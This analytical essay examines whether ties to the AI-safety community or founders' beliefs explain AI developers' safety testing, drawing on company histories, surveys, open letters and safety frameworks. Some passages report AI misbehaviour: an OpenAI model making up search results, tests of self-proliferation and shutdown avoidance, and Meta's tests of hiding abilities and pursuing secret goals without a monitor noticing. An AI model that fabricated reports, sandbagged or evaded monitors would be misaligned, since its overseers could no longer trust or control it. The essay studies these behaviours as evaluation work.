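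In 2017 Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million over three years, and Holden Karnofsky joined the board. Open Philanthropy said it expected the partnership to matter more than the money. It also disclosed that Karnofsky shared a house with two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, and was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. The people involved were therefore already close before the grant, although the grant looks like a way to establish a tie.

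Karnofsky left OpenAI's board in 2021, around the time Amodei's group left the company. OpenAI still gave outsiders early access to GPT-4 in 2022 to test it for dangerous capabilities, and it published the results in March 2023. A 2021 OpenAI paper had already considered whether the company's coding model could help attackers, so testing may have started gradually. The 2022 testing counts somewhat against the idea that testing depended on people like Amodei and Karnofsky being there. But the testers included Christiano's new organisation, so OpenAI kept some of its ties to former insiders.

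### Anthropic

Anthropic's founders were part of the community before they started the company. Amodei had advised Open Philanthropy, and in 2017 he discussed the dangers of AI on the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a charity that advises people on careers tackling such problems. He and his colleagues left OpenAI after disputes with its leaders. According to the journalist Karen Hao, Amodei felt that Altman had misled him about the commercial release of GPT-3.

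Tallinn led Anthropic's first funding round, of $124 million, in May 2021. Dustin Moskovitz, the Facebook co-founder whose fortune pays for Open Philanthropy's grants, also invested. Tallinn has since said that the company could have raised as much without him, perhaps on better terms, and that he thinks the founders didn't want investors' desire for profit to play a big part in their early plans. If he is right, the founders took his money because of what they already believed. This is the best evidence in these histories that founders' beliefs lead to ties, which is one of the two links the confounder explanation needs. However, Tallinn is defending his own investment, and he concedes that having sympathetic backers may have helped Anthropic recruit.

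In a 2022 funding round, FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange founded by Sam Bankman-Fried, then a leading donor to the community, bought about $500 million of Anthropic's shares. FTX collapsed that November for reasons unrelated to AI, and its bankruptcy estate sold the shares in 2024, which makes the episode close to a natural experiment in losing a tie to the community. Anthropic's testing expanded in the meantime, so the loss did the testing no visible harm. But the shares had no voting rights, Anthropic had already received the money, and it had many other ties, so the episode shows little about what would happen to a company that lost its only tie.

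After FTX collapsed, Anthropic's leaders had good reason to distance themselves from effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and supplies much of the AI safety community's money and staff. FTX's founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had been the movement's most famous donor. In 2025 Daniela Amodei told a journalist that she didn't identify with the term. By then she had married Karnofsky, who had joined Anthropic, and her brother had been among the first to sign a pledge, promoted by the movement, to give away a tenth of his income. An analyst who relied on how leaders describe themselves would have concluded that the company's ties to the movement were weakening, when they were as strong as ever.

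### xAI

When Musk founded xAI in 2023, he had a long record of worrying about existential risk from AI and a direct link to the community concerned with it. His safety adviser was Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, the non-profit behind that year's statement on extinction risk. xAI therefore seemed to start with everything that would lead to testing under either the ties explanation or the founder-ideology explanation, but it tested less than Meta.

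The ties were weak, though. Hendrycks is one part-time adviser, and Musk's gift to the Future of Life Institute gave it no say over his companies, whereas Tallinn's investments at least made him a shareholder. The gift doesn't seem to have won Musk favourable treatment either, since the institute gave xAI low grades.

### Developers that formed few ties

Mark Zuckerberg had a chance to form ties and declined it. When Facebook was bidding for DeepMind, according to Cade Metz's book *Genius Makers*, he balked at the founders' demand for an independent ethics board. According to the LessWrong review, Facebook offered more money than Google, but Hassabis turned it down because Zuckerberg didn't see that AI mattered more than virtual reality or 3D printing. If Facebook had accepted the board and won the bidding, the American developer with the weakest ties would have owned one of the developers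 with the strongest ties.

At the 2014 dinner where Zuckerberg tried to talk Musk out of his fears, Zuckerberg's researchers argued that Bostrom's ideas had nothing to do with the systems that DeepMind was building. Zuckerberg therefore knew the community's main argument and rejected it. He also had a personal connection to the community through Moskovitz, his roommate at Harvard. Meta was within the community's reach and received invitations, so it is the best example of a founder's beliefs preventing ties. Yet by July 2024 Meta had tested whether Llama 3.1 helped people plan cyberattacks or attacks with chemical and biological weapons. It seems that Zuckerberg's disbelief kept Meta from forming ties with the community for years but did not stop it from testing its models.

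Mistral's founders also knew what they were rejecting, since Arthur Mensch had worked at DeepMind and his two co-founders had worked at Meta. There is no record of the existential-risk community offering them money or advice, or of their asking for it. They didn't need it, because Mistral raised €105 million from ordinary investors within a few months of its founding.

The contrast with DeepMind suggests that founding year is another confounder. In 2010 few investors took general AI seriously, and the ones who did went to events like the Singularity Summit, so even founders with no interest in safety would have had to look for money there. By 2023 any well-qualified team could raise money almost anywhere. Older companies have therefore had more reason to form ties, and more time to build strong models and testing programmes. Companies founded later could still choose to form ties, as Anthropic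 and xAI did, but company age may explain some of the association between ties and testing, whatever the founders believed.

The AI safety community had little chance to form early ties with DeepSeek. Liang Wenfeng funded the company through his hedge fund, so it needed no outside investors, and it hired largely from Chinese universities. Suspicion between the United States and China would also have made a partnership with an American or British safety funder awkward for both sides. Z.ai and Alibaba were closer to the international discussion but also relied on Chinese money. The lack of early ties is therefore very weak evidence of what these companies' founders believed, and counting them alongside Meta as developers that avoided the community would exaggerate the evidence for founder ideology as an explanation.

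### Where the worry came from

The community shaped what some founders believed, but it didn't persuade everyone who encountered it. Altman and Musk praised Bostrom's book within months of its publication, around the time they began warning the public about AI. Zuckerberg heard the same argument and dismissed it. Thiel paid for the community's conferences and wanted AI to arrive sooner. Mensch spent more than two years at a company with a safety team and left thinking there was little evidence for existential risk.

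One explanation is that contact with the community persuades people who are already inclined to agree. Legg expected human-level AI before he won the Singularity Institute's prize, and Musk spoke to Hassabis before reading Bostrom. For people like them, the community probably turned a vague belief that AI would be important into a specific belief that it could kill everyone. The histories don't show how worried they were beforehand.

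Another explanation is that founders' interests affected how receptive they were. Musk had just lost DeepMind to Google and could use an argument for why Google shouldn't control AI, while Zuckerberg was hiring AI researchers and had reason to reject it. Tallinn similarly thinks investors tend to deny the danger because they almost never meet a start-up that harms the world by succeeding, and because it is harder to raise money for a company that might. Such habits of mind could keep founders who depend on venture capital away from the community without any cynicism on their part.

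### Whether the community helped to create the leading companies

In February 2023 Altman wrote that Yudkowsky had done more than anyone else to accelerate general AI. He said Yudkowsky had helped DeepMind get funded and "was critical in the decision to start openai". Altman was partly teasing a critic, but he was mostly right about the history. Yudkowsky introduced DeepMind's founders to their first large investor, Musk and Altman started OpenAI partly out of fear of DeepMind, and Anthropic's founders left OpenAI and accepted money from Tallinn.

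Some members of the community consider this its worst mistake. They argue that people who thought of themselves as safety researchers did much of the work that started the race. Amodei's group scaled up GPT-2 and GPT-3, and four of Anthropic's seven founders co-wrote a 2020 paper showing that language models improve predictably with more data and computing power, which gave competitors a reason to build bigger ones. Critics also point to a 2017 paper on training AI with human feedback, which Christiano wrote with Legg, Amodei and others as safety research, because the method later made chatbots polite and useful enough to sell.

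The usual defence is that somebody else would have done all this. Tallinn expects that Anthropic would have raised venture capital without him. Others add that the alternative could have been worse, with large technology companies building the same models a few years later and nobody there asking about extinction. This is plausible, but nobody can check what would have happened.

How much credit the community deserves for testing depends on what would have happened without the community. If the same founders would have started the same companies with the same worries, the community deserves little credit for their tests and little blame for the race. If less worried people would have built equally strong models at the same time, it deserves a good deal of credit, because developers that test are in the lead instead of developers that don't. If strong models would have arrived years later,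 it deserves blame for bringing the danger forward, and the tests partly remedy a problem it helped cause. People who want to claim the credit and avoid the blame need the second case to be true.

DeepMind would probably have struggled without Thiel in 2010, when few others would have funded general AI. Given Musk's quarrel with Google, OpenAI's founders might well have started something without Yudkowsky, but by Altman's account it probably wouldn't have been that company at that time. Critics also note that Google invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, but didn't make such models a priority until ChatGPT succeeded, which suggests that progress would have been slower for at least a while without OpenAI. If Tallinn is right about the money, the community affected Anthropic's existence least, although Anthropic has the most ties to it. The community therefore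 probably deserves some of both the credit and the blame, and the case for blame is strongest where its help was most necessary.

The community helped to decide which companies exist, so any comparison of the nine developers is affected by its influence on the sample as well as on the companies' behaviour. A company that might have started in 2015 without any interest in safety, if its would-be staff and investors hadn't gone to OpenAI, can't appear in the table.

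### Ties that testing created

The first outside tests of GPT-4 grew out of earlier ties to OpenAI. Christiano left the company in 2021 and founded the Alignment Research Center. Its evaluation team, led by Beth Barnes, who had also worked at OpenAI, tested for self-proliferation, including whether a model could avoid being shut down. The team later became METR, an independent organisation that measures what AI models can do on their own.

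The testers wrote a small program that let a language model run commands on a server and hand parts of a task to copies of itself. They then gave it steps towards that goal, such as improving its own code. One older OpenAI model searched a file, got no results, and wrote a confident summary of made-up matches. The team could test that model without OpenAI's help because it was already on sale, but they needed the company's permission to test an unreleased model like GPT-4.

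The team planned to write a standard, get friendly companies to sign up to it, and then ask governments to make it compulsory. Starting with friendly companies was sensible, but it meant that companies with ties to the team would be the first to have outside tests. The testers also admitted that some results depended on their own judgement, which created a risk that they would go easier on companies they liked.

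Meta, by contrast, was testing its models before it had a tie to Apollo Research, a group from the safety community. It published tests on Llama 3.1 in 2024, and Apollo was one of the outside testers of Muse Spark in 2026. An analyst comparing developers in 2026 would count Apollo as one of Meta's links to the community, and might conclude that this link led to a testing programme that was already at least two years old. METR and Apollo also work with other developers, so a long list of outside testers may only show that a company had something to test and was willing to let people see it.

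Hiring also makes it hard to tell whether ties or testing came first, because many of the people who know how to run these tests belong to the existential risk community. Google DeepMind hired Toby Shevlane from the Centre for the Governance of AI, and he led the 2023 paper that defined dangerous capability tests. The company may have hired him because it already wanted such tests, or he may have persuaded it to want them. Some later hires are easier to interpret. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith left Open Philanthropy for Anthropic in late 2025 to help design the character of its Claude models. Anthropic had been publishing tests since 2023, so he can't have been the reason it started, although he adds to its ties in any later count.

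Dates can settle much of the question of which came first. An analyst should count only the ties a company had before its first test, and leave out the testers themselves. By that rule, Meta has almost no ties and still tests, while xAI has a few and tests less. DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic keep most of their ties, which are older than the companies. The remaining association between ties and testing comes almost entirely from those three, and their histories are so closely connected that they are closer to one case than to three.

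### Ties that criticism ended

Members of the community often criticise companies that test too little, and criticism can end a relationship. This is reverse causation again, because weak testing leads to weak ties. In a made-up example, 100 developers all have ties and half of them test, for reasons unrelated to the ties. Critics condemn the 50 that don't test, and 30 of those stop talking to the community. Of the 70 developers that still have ties, 50 (71%) test, while none of the 30 without ties do. This gap appears even though ties have no effect on testing.

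Something like this may have happened to Meta. In September 2023 activists protested outside its San Francisco office because it let anyone download its models, and its chief scientist, Yann LeCun, spent that year arguing with the community in public. But Zuckerberg had rejected the community's ideas nine years earlier, so the protest could at most have hardened his view. Mistral objected to the Future of Life Institute's methods after getting a bad grade. xAI stopped answering the institute's survey after getting a D, but it gave no reason and may simply have had fewer people left to complete it.

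Criticism doesn't always have this effect, because companies can quarrel with one part of the community while working with another. In 2025 OpenAI sent subpoenas to several non-profits that had criticised its plans to restructure, including Encode and the Midas Project, but it continued to let Apollo test its models. Critics on LessWrong accuse Anthropic of breaking its early promises and weakening safety laws, and some of its staff reply there at length. One, who joined in 2021, wrote that he would have resigned years ago if he agreed with the critics. When a critic asked 80,000 Hours to stop advertising jobs at OpenAI and Anthropic, the charity took down one listing and kept most of the others.

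OpenAI and Anthropic had dozens of personal links to the community when the criticism came, so they could lose several and still stay in touch with it. Mistral had too few links to lose any. Criticism is therefore more likely to cut off developers that were already distant, which would turn an early difference in founders' beliefs into a larger difference in ties.

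## Staff and company culture: surveys, open letters and hiring

A founder's beliefs can also affect testing through the people who work at the company, even if the founder never orders or forbids a test. In *The People Make the Place* (1987), the organisational psychologist Benjamin Schneider described how this could happen. In his model, people apply to organisations whose goals appeal to them (attraction), organisations hire applicants who seem to fit (selection), and people who don't fit leave (attrition). Because the founder sets the initial goals, the staff gradually come to resemble the founder and one another.

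### How small preferences add up

Differences in who applies, who is hired and who leaves can together have a large effect on staff views, even if each is fairly weak. Suppose that 3,000 of 10,000 AI researchers worry about existential risk, and that a founder who dismisses it starts a company. Ten percent of the worried researchers apply, compared with 20% of the others. The company hires 10% of the worried applicants and 20% of the others, perhaps because interviewers find the worried ones a little odd. That makes 30 worried people among 310 hires, even if nobody tells recruiters to avoid them. If half of the worried staff and a quarter of the others then leave, 15 of the remaining 225 are worried, or about 7%, compared with 30% of all researchers. If all the preferences were reversed, as they might be under a worried founder, 72% of the staff would be worried.

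Some events in the companies' founding histories fit this model. Shane Legg asked about risk in DeepMind's job interviews, which was a form of selection, and the departures from OpenAI that led to Anthropic were a form of attrition.

Rapid growth probably weakens a founder's influence on company culture. If a company doubles its staff every year and nobody leaves, three-quarters of the staff have joined in the past two years. Many of them bring habits from previous employers, and the founder can't interview them all. Schneider's model should therefore describe a lab of 50 people better than a company of 10,000, where managers may simply need good engineers quickly.

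### When culture is a separate cause

If the founder's beliefs determined who joined, and those people then sought out the AI safety community and pushed for tests, culture is only a mediator through which the founder's beliefs affect testing. Adjusting for staff views would then hide much of the founder's influence.

Company culture is a separate confounder if it didn't come from the founders. A company might, for example, hire a whole team from a rival or buy a lab that already has its own habits. When Google bought DeepMind in 2014, DeepMind brought its staff and its interest in safety with it, so Google's founders didn't create that culture, though DeepMind's founders largely did. Whether founder ideology explains DeepMind's testing then depends on which company's founders the analyst means.

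Staff culture may affect safety testing independently, or it may only pass on the founder's beliefs about existential risk. These possibilities are easiest to tell apart when staff and founder disagree. If culture only passes on the founder's beliefs, worried staff under a dismissive founder should be rare, and testing should reflect the founder's level of concern. If culture is a separate cause, testing should reflect the staff's.

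Adjusting for staff views also partly adjusts for community ties, because some of the worried staff come from the AI safety community.

### What AI researchers believe

AI researchers differ in their views on risk, which makes it possible for founders to sort them by those views. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) emailed a survey to 1,090 people, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and got 111 responses. Respondents rated their familiarity with technical ideas and their agreement with nine statements about AI risk.

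The respondents' answers formed two clusters. One group saw AI as a controllable tool. They tended to think that future systems would have no goals of their own, that people could always switch off a misbehaving AI, and that catastrophic risks are overstated. They also wanted artificial general intelligence sooner. The other group saw AI as an uncontrollable agent and expected advanced systems to develop a drive to preserve themselves.

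In the survey, 78% of experts (77% in the results table) agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. This is weaker evidence of worry than it seems, because 43% agreed that catastrophic risks from AI are generally overstated. The two figures add up to at least 120%, so if the same people answered both questions, at least a fifth agreed with both.

Many respondents didn't know the community's main ideas. About 63% had at most heard the name of "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue the same intermediate ones, such as staying switched on. The figure was 58% for "scalable oversight", which covers ways to supervise systems more capable than their supervisors. Only 15% of those familiar with scalable oversight thought that people could always turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41% of the rest.

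Field suggests that some scepticism comes from not knowing the safety research. If so, contact with the safety community should make people more worried. But the correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking that others overstate the risk was only −0.23, so this knowledge accounts for about 5% of the variation in that opinion. People who are already worried may also read more about safety.

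The survey included an experiment on this question. Field randomly assigned participants to read one of four passages: three warned about AI or other technologies, and the fourth was a magazine article that didn't mention extinction. Opinions barely changed, and the changes weren't statistically significant. This is slight evidence against the idea that the community's arguments persuade people, but a short passage is a poor substitute for years of contact, and only 87 people reached the questions after it.

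About 66% of respondents to Field's survey were academics and 16% worked in industry. Field didn't break down the answers by employer, so the survey can't show whether Anthropic's staff worry more than Meta's. Industry respondents agreed more strongly than safety researchers that people overstate the risk (3.57 against 1.57 on a five-point scale). But these averages probably come from about 14 industry respondents and seven safety researchers, because the published averages for the two groups are all multiples of one-fourteenth and one-seventh respectively. Most of the safety researchers came through the fellowship programme that funded the survey. The response rate was about 10%, and people interested in AI safety may have been more likely to reply.

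### The "Pacing the Frontier" letter

An open letter of 28 July 2026 gives some information about staff at particular companies. Its signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", but did not ask for a slowdown now. The letter had 1,134 signatures at launch (The Next Web, *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*), and Willison quotes a later count of 1,324.

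The table combines two sources. *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026) gives the number of signatories from each of the main employers, along with a copy of the list of signatories posted on the day the letter came out. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by thezvi, quotes the signing rates from Andrew Trask. Trask counted signatures that evening, when there were slightly more, and divided them by the number of employees shown on LinkedIn.

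| Employer | Signatories in the copied list | Staff on LinkedIn | Signing rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 533 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 330 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
| Google, including DeepMind | 191 | 10,219 | 1.9% |
| Meta | 62 | Not counted | Not known |
| All others | 18 | Not counted | Not known |

Anthropic's staff were about three times as likely to sign as OpenAI's and five times as likely as Google's. This fits Schneider's model, since Anthropic's founders have long been worried and belong to the community. But Google DeepMind's rate is lower than OpenAI's, although Sam Altman has softened his warnings and Demis Hassabis has not. xAI fits the model worst, because Elon Musk has warned about extinction for longer than any of the other leaders, yet according to thezvi, xAI was the one conspicuous absence from the list. Wayt reported in *The SpaceXAI Exodus* that more than 50 researchers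 and engineers had left xAI since SpaceX bought it, so it may have had fewer people left to sign.

The rates are rough. The 10,219 figure seems to cover only Google DeepMind, but the signatories include people from other parts of Google, such as a security executive at Google Cloud, so the true rate at DeepMind is lower than 1.9%.

A signature is also poor evidence of belief in existential risk, since the letter doesn't mention extinction. thezvi thinks its organisers kept the wording vague so that people with different views of the danger could sign. One OpenAI signatory described a "deadly race towards an intelligence explosion", while another wrote that he didn't know whether anyone would ever need to slow AI down. The Decoder notes that the signatories disagree with one another.

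Signing was also riskier for staff at some companies than at others. Amodei and several other Anthropic founders signed, and the company endorsed the letter. OpenAI endorsed it too, and Altman said his company had helped shape the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Staff at these companies could sign with their employer's approval, but about nine in ten people at Anthropic didn't. They may have disagreed, been busy, or seen no point in signing when their chief executive already had.

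Meta's 62 signatures are more informative because Mark Zuckerberg's position was different. *AI's manifesto war* (Axios, 2026) reports that on the day of the letter he presented widely available "personal superintelligence" as a safeguard against a future controlled by a few companies and governments. Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao, signed anyway, as did its director of alignment and risk and several people with preparedness or risk evaluations in their job titles. Evidently, people who worry about the danger can work at a company whose founder dismisses it, and some of them work on its tests. This is some evidence that Meta's culture does not depend only on Zuckerberg's beliefs, though the signatories are a tiny share of its tens of thousands of employees.

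A lack of signatures is weaker evidence about staff views at the other developers. Staff at DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba had little reason to petition the US government. Communicate Online's *AI leaders urge US government to prepare safeguards as automation accelerates* lists Mistral among the signatories' employers, which would be interesting given Arthur Mensch's views. If any Mistral staff signed, the copied list includes at most eight of them, because only 18 people on it worked outside the four main companies and at least ten of those were at Thinking Machines, Inherent, Microsoft or Amazon.

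The number of signatures from each company also depends on the letter's subject. An earlier letter supported Anthropic in its dispute with the US Defense Secretary, Pete Hegseth, over military uses of AI. It had over 450 signatures, almost 400 from Google and the rest from OpenAI, according to Engadget. On the July letter, OpenAI's staff outnumbered Google's by almost two to one. Using signatures to measure how much staff care about the dangers of AI would therefore rank Google higher on the earlier letter and OpenAI higher on the July one.

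### Staff who can't speak freely

Open letters show only the views of people who feel able to sign them. In 2024, current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind wrote in an open letter, often called the "right to warn" letter, that broad confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing concerns outside their companies, and they asked for protection from retaliation (South China Morning Post, *OpenAI, Google DeepMind employees sign open letter calling for whistle-blower protections*). OpenAI had recently dissolved one of its best-known safety teams. In 2026, 267 of the first 1,134 signatories still chose to be anonymous, although two of the companies had endorsed the letter.

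In March 2025 an arbitrator ordered Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former policy director at Facebook, to stop promoting *Careless People*, her memoir of working there, after Meta argued that the book broke a non-disparagement clause in the agreement she signed when she left. The case wasn't about AI testing, but it could discourage Meta staff from publicly voicing doubts about a test.

Anthropic has promised not to use non-disparagement terms in ways that would discourage people from raising safety concerns publicly. This makes companies harder to compare. If staff can complain freely at one company and not at another, the first will appear to have more internal conflict over safety, even if its staff are happier with how it handles risk.

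### Scoring a company's culture

The most detailed attempt to score culture at AI companies is part of a wider study of their safety frameworks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored 12 companies' frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Three of the criteria concern culture: whether leaders clearly commit to managing risk ("tone from the top"), whether staff think about risk in their daily work (risk culture), and whether staff can report problems safely (speak-up culture).

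| Developer | Tone from the top | Risk culture | Speak-up culture | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 50% | 50% | 90% | 63% |
| xAI | 50% | 50% | 75% | 58% |
| OpenAI | 25% | 10% | 25% | 20% |
| Google DeepMind | 10% | 25% | 0% | 12% |
| Meta | 10% | 0% | 0% | 3% |

The developer whose leader is most dismissive of existential risk has the lowest culture score, as the founder-ideology explanation predicts. But culture scores hardly match the testing records. The correlation between the five developers' rankings for culture and for 2026 risk assessment grades is about 0.1, where 1 would mean the same order. This is mainly because xAI ranks second for culture and last for testing. Mistral, Z.ai, DeepSeek and Alibaba had no published framework to score.

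xAI's score shows how little a document can reveal about culture. Half marks for tone rest on sentences such as one stating that xAI "seriously considers safety and security". Half marks for risk culture rest on a statement that the company may survey its employees about future developments in AI. Stelling and colleagues themselves point out that xAI released Grok 4 without a model card after committing to share its test results. Google DeepMind got 10% for tone partly because its framework merely describes itself as a complement to Google's existing safety practices. Zeros for speaking up can be equally misleading, since a large company may have a reporting policy that its framework doesn't mention.

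Nvidia got the highest score for risk culture, 75%, for describing safety drills and interviews with engineers about early signs of risk. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, has compared AI to a microwave oven. A company can evidently document good risk management practices even if its leader doesn't worry about extinction.

The tone criterion rewards leaders for writing that AI is dangerous, so it largely measures the same thing as their public statements. An analyst who treated it as an independent measure of culture would count the founder's words twice.

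### Responsible staff at irresponsible companies

Even a good measure of what staff believe might not predict what their company does. Some people argue that an AI company could act recklessly even if every employee would prefer it not to. For a company run only for profit, bankruptcy and the destruction of the world are equally bad, because either would leave it worth nothing. If racing ahead carries a 5% chance of destroying the world and slowing down carries a 10% chance of bankruptcy, racing is in the company's financial interest, but nearly all its employees would rather risk their jobs.

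The company can still avoid or override employees' objections even if its leaders aren't malicious. It might hire people who don't like to argue, keep knowledge of the risks within a small team, or give that team too little money. Employees also face a coordination problem. If delaying a launch would take 30 engineers refusing to work on it, one who refuses alone may lose their job without delaying it, so all 30 might go along with a launch they all oppose. Some worried employees may even support racing because they think that if their employer went bankrupt, a more reckless company would take its place.

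This argument applies more convincingly to pausing than to testing. Tests cost much less than a pause and rarely threaten a company's survival, so worried staff should find it easier to get tests approved. That would help explain why the developers with the best testing records have also weakened their promises to pause.

Critics reply that many researchers who are very worried about extinction refuse to join the leading companies, and that others join but leave because they feel sidelined. They argue that most of the people who remain don't have strong views about extinction, so the company isn't overriding them. Schneider's model would predict the same pattern. If the critics are right, a survey of current staff would miss the worried researchers who refused to join or left.

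A simpler explanation for staff without strong views is that most people at any company see their work as just a job, and a company that grows quickly will hire many such people without filtering anyone out. This explanation fits OpenAI less well, since it started with unusually worried founders and later lost several prominent safety researchers. Its 3.3% signing rate is consistent with either growth or filtering.

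Researchers could separate these explanations by asking the same questions of people who turned down an offer, people who accepted, and people who later left. If filtering matters, those who declined or left should be more worried about existential risk than those who stayed, and the gap should be larger at companies whose founders dismiss the risk. Researchers would need to decide in advance how large a gap would count as evidence of filtering. Otherwise, someone who found no gap could still claim that the company filtered people in a subtler way, such as by judging "culture fit".

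## Changes within companies: Meta, OpenAI and xAI

Meta and xAI differ in many ways that nobody has measured, and comparing a company with its own past removes some of those differences. Meta had the same controlling founder, home country and founding date in 2024 and 2026, so none of these can by itself explain why its testing changed between the two years.

### What a before-and-after comparison can show

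Suppose that a company's testing in any year is the sum of three parts:

testing = fixed traits + (b × ties) + other changing factors

Here b is the number of extra tests that one more tie to the AI safety community produces. Subtracting an earlier year from a later one gives:

change in testing = (b × change in ties) + change in other factors

Comparing a company with its own past removes the effect of its fixed traits, even if nobody knows what they are. Suppose an American company with no ties publishes three tests one year, then hires a safety researcher and publishes five the next. A French company with no ties publishes none in either year. Comparing the two companies in the second year would suggest that the researcher added five tests, while comparing the American company with its own past would suggest only two.

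Comparing a company with itself over time doesn't rule out other causes of a change in testing. The company may have built a stronger model that year, or a new law may have come into force. The comparison also removes the effect of a fixed trait, such as a founder's worry about existential risk, only if that effect is constant. The worry might have no effect while models are weak and a large one once they become dangerous, so testing could increase even if the worry stayed the same. Departures are also hard to interpret, because safety staff may resign after testing has already weakened, and a testing programme may continue for years after the people who built it have left.

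A partial remedy is to subtract the change at companies where nothing similar happened, a method economists call difference-in-differences. The Future of Life Institute gave seven developers overall safety scores in July 2025 and again a year later.

| Developer | July 2025 | July 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.64 | 2.66 | +0.02 |
| OpenAI | 2.10 | 2.28 | +0.18 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.76 | 2.01 | +0.25 |
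| xAI | 1.23 | 0.65 | −0.58 |
| Meta | 1.06 | 1.32 | +0.26 |
| Z.ai | 0.62 | 0.88 | +0.26 |
| DeepSeek | 0.37 | 0.47 | +0.10 |

Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Z.ai and DeepSeek gained 0.16 points on average. Meta gained 0.10 more than that average and OpenAI 0.02 more, while xAI's change was 0.74 below it. Meta replaced the people in charge of its AI work that year, but Google DeepMind improved by about as much under the same chief executive. The scores cover far more than testing, and the institute added indicators between the two editions, so the comparison is only a reason for caution about attributing a company's whole improvement to events there.

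Different things changed at Meta, OpenAI and xAI, so the explanations make different predictions for each.

| Company | What changed | Who stayed | If founder ideology drives testing | If ties drive testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | The people running AI, in 2025 | Zuckerberg | Little change | More testing once the new people bring ties |
| OpenAI | Ties on the board and staff, in 2023 and 2024 | Altman | Steady testing, or less if his worry faded | Less testing |
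| xAI | Co-founders and safety staff, by early 2026 | Musk | Steady testing | Less testing |

If neither matters, safety testing should depend on model capabilities and government demands. Both have increased, so testing should have increased at all three companies.

### Meta: new people under the same founder

Meta was testing for dangerous capabilities before it had much contact with the AI safety community. *Llama 2* (2023) describes tests of whether Meta's models could help people make nuclear, biological, chemical or cyber weapons. The testers found only marginal problems, which Meta says it mitigated. Meta released Llama 2 in July 2023, three days before it and other companies promised the White House that they would test for such dangers.

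Meta's studies in 2024 were more ambitious because they measured whether people did better with the model than without it. For *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta recruited teams of two and gave them six hours to plan a fictitious biological or chemical attack. Some teams had no formal training in the relevant fields and others had a little. Control teams could use only the internet, while the others could also use Llama 3 with web search, code execution and a library of hundreds of relevant scientific papers. The teams with Llama didn't do significantly better, and Meta concluded that releasing the model carried a low risk. However, the study tested planning rather than the ability to make a weapon, and it could have missed a modest benefit.

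The hacking study in *CYBERSECEVAL 3* (2024) had a weaker design. Meta recruited 62 of its own employees, 31 of them experts in attacking computer systems. They spent an hour on hacking challenges with a search engine, then an hour on different challenges with a search engine and Llama 3. Since everyone had the model in the second hour and there was no control group, any improvement may have come from warming up rather than from Llama 3. Comparisons of one company before and after a change have the same weakness.

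Meta carried out these studies while its chief scientist, Yann LeCun, was publicly dismissing existential risk. This is weaker evidence against the founder-ideology explanation than it appears, because LeCun didn't run the division that built Llama, and Mark Zuckerberg had said it made sense to worry about biological weapons. The published studies covered weapons and hacking, which Zuckerberg took fairly seriously, and left out loss of control, which he didn't. His beliefs therefore match Meta's choice of which risks to test better than its decision to test at all.

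The same limits appear in Meta's first safety framework, which it published after signing an international set of safety commitments in May 2024. The *Frontier AI Framework* (Meta, 2025) covers only cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons. In terms similar to LeCun's, Meta explained that this would let it concentrate on urgent dangers instead of theoretical ones that the technology it was building might never present.

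In June 2025 Zuckerberg hired Alexandr Wang, the head of the data company Scale AI, to run Meta's AI work, and in November LeCun announced that he would leave at the end of the year. Zuckerberg had been disappointed by the Llama 4 models and seems to have wanted a faster lab, not a more cautious one. Wang's views on risk were therefore more or less incidental to his hiring, which makes it closer to a natural experiment, and more useful as evidence, than a founder choosing a safety adviser.

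However, Wang brought ties to safety researchers as well as his beliefs. He had written his paper on the dangers of superintelligence with Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, and their two organisations had built tests together. If Meta's testing changed because of Wang, the company's history can't show whether his convictions or his contacts mattered more.

Meta published a new framework in April 2026, and the differences from the first version are large.

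| | February 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Dangers covered | Cyberattack; chemical and biological weapons | The same, plus loss of control |
| A "high" risk model | Do not release; work to reduce the risk | Release only with safeguards that reduce the risk |
| A "critical" risk model | Stop development until safeguards are adequate | Continue development only with adequate safeguards |
| Who approves a release | A leadership team | The chief AI officer or the director of alignment and risk |
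| Publication | Research papers and model cards | A safety report for each frontier model |

The biggest addition in Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* is loss of control, meaning that people lose, and can't feasibly regain, the ability to direct, modify, contain or shut down an AI system. Meta looks for two early signs, that it can no longer judge a model's safety before release or can no longer monitor the model in use. The framework also commits Meta to evaluating "emergent, less substantiated risks", nearly the opposite of its 2025 position on theoretical dangers.

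The 2026 version is also weaker in places. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute counted Meta among the companies that had retreated from promises to pause, and the change from "stop development" to "develop with mitigations" supports their view. The first version required Meta to stop while it looked for adequate safeguards, though the practical difference may be small because both versions let work resume once safeguards are good enough.

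Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, dated 28 April 2026, describes what the company did under the new rules. In biology and chemistry, Muse Spark scored 87.3% on a test of finding errors in laboratory protocols, above the 77.5% Meta measured for OpenAI's GPT-5.4. It was weaker at hacking than its rivals, solving 65.4% of the tasks on one benchmark, against a reported 93% for Claude Opus 4.6, and none of the ten scenarios on a harder one.

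To assess loss-of-control risk, Meta tested whether the finished model and a version without safety training could automate AI research, hide their abilities during a test, or pursue a secret goal without a monitoring system noticing. It concluded that the model wasn't capable enough to be dangerous in these ways.

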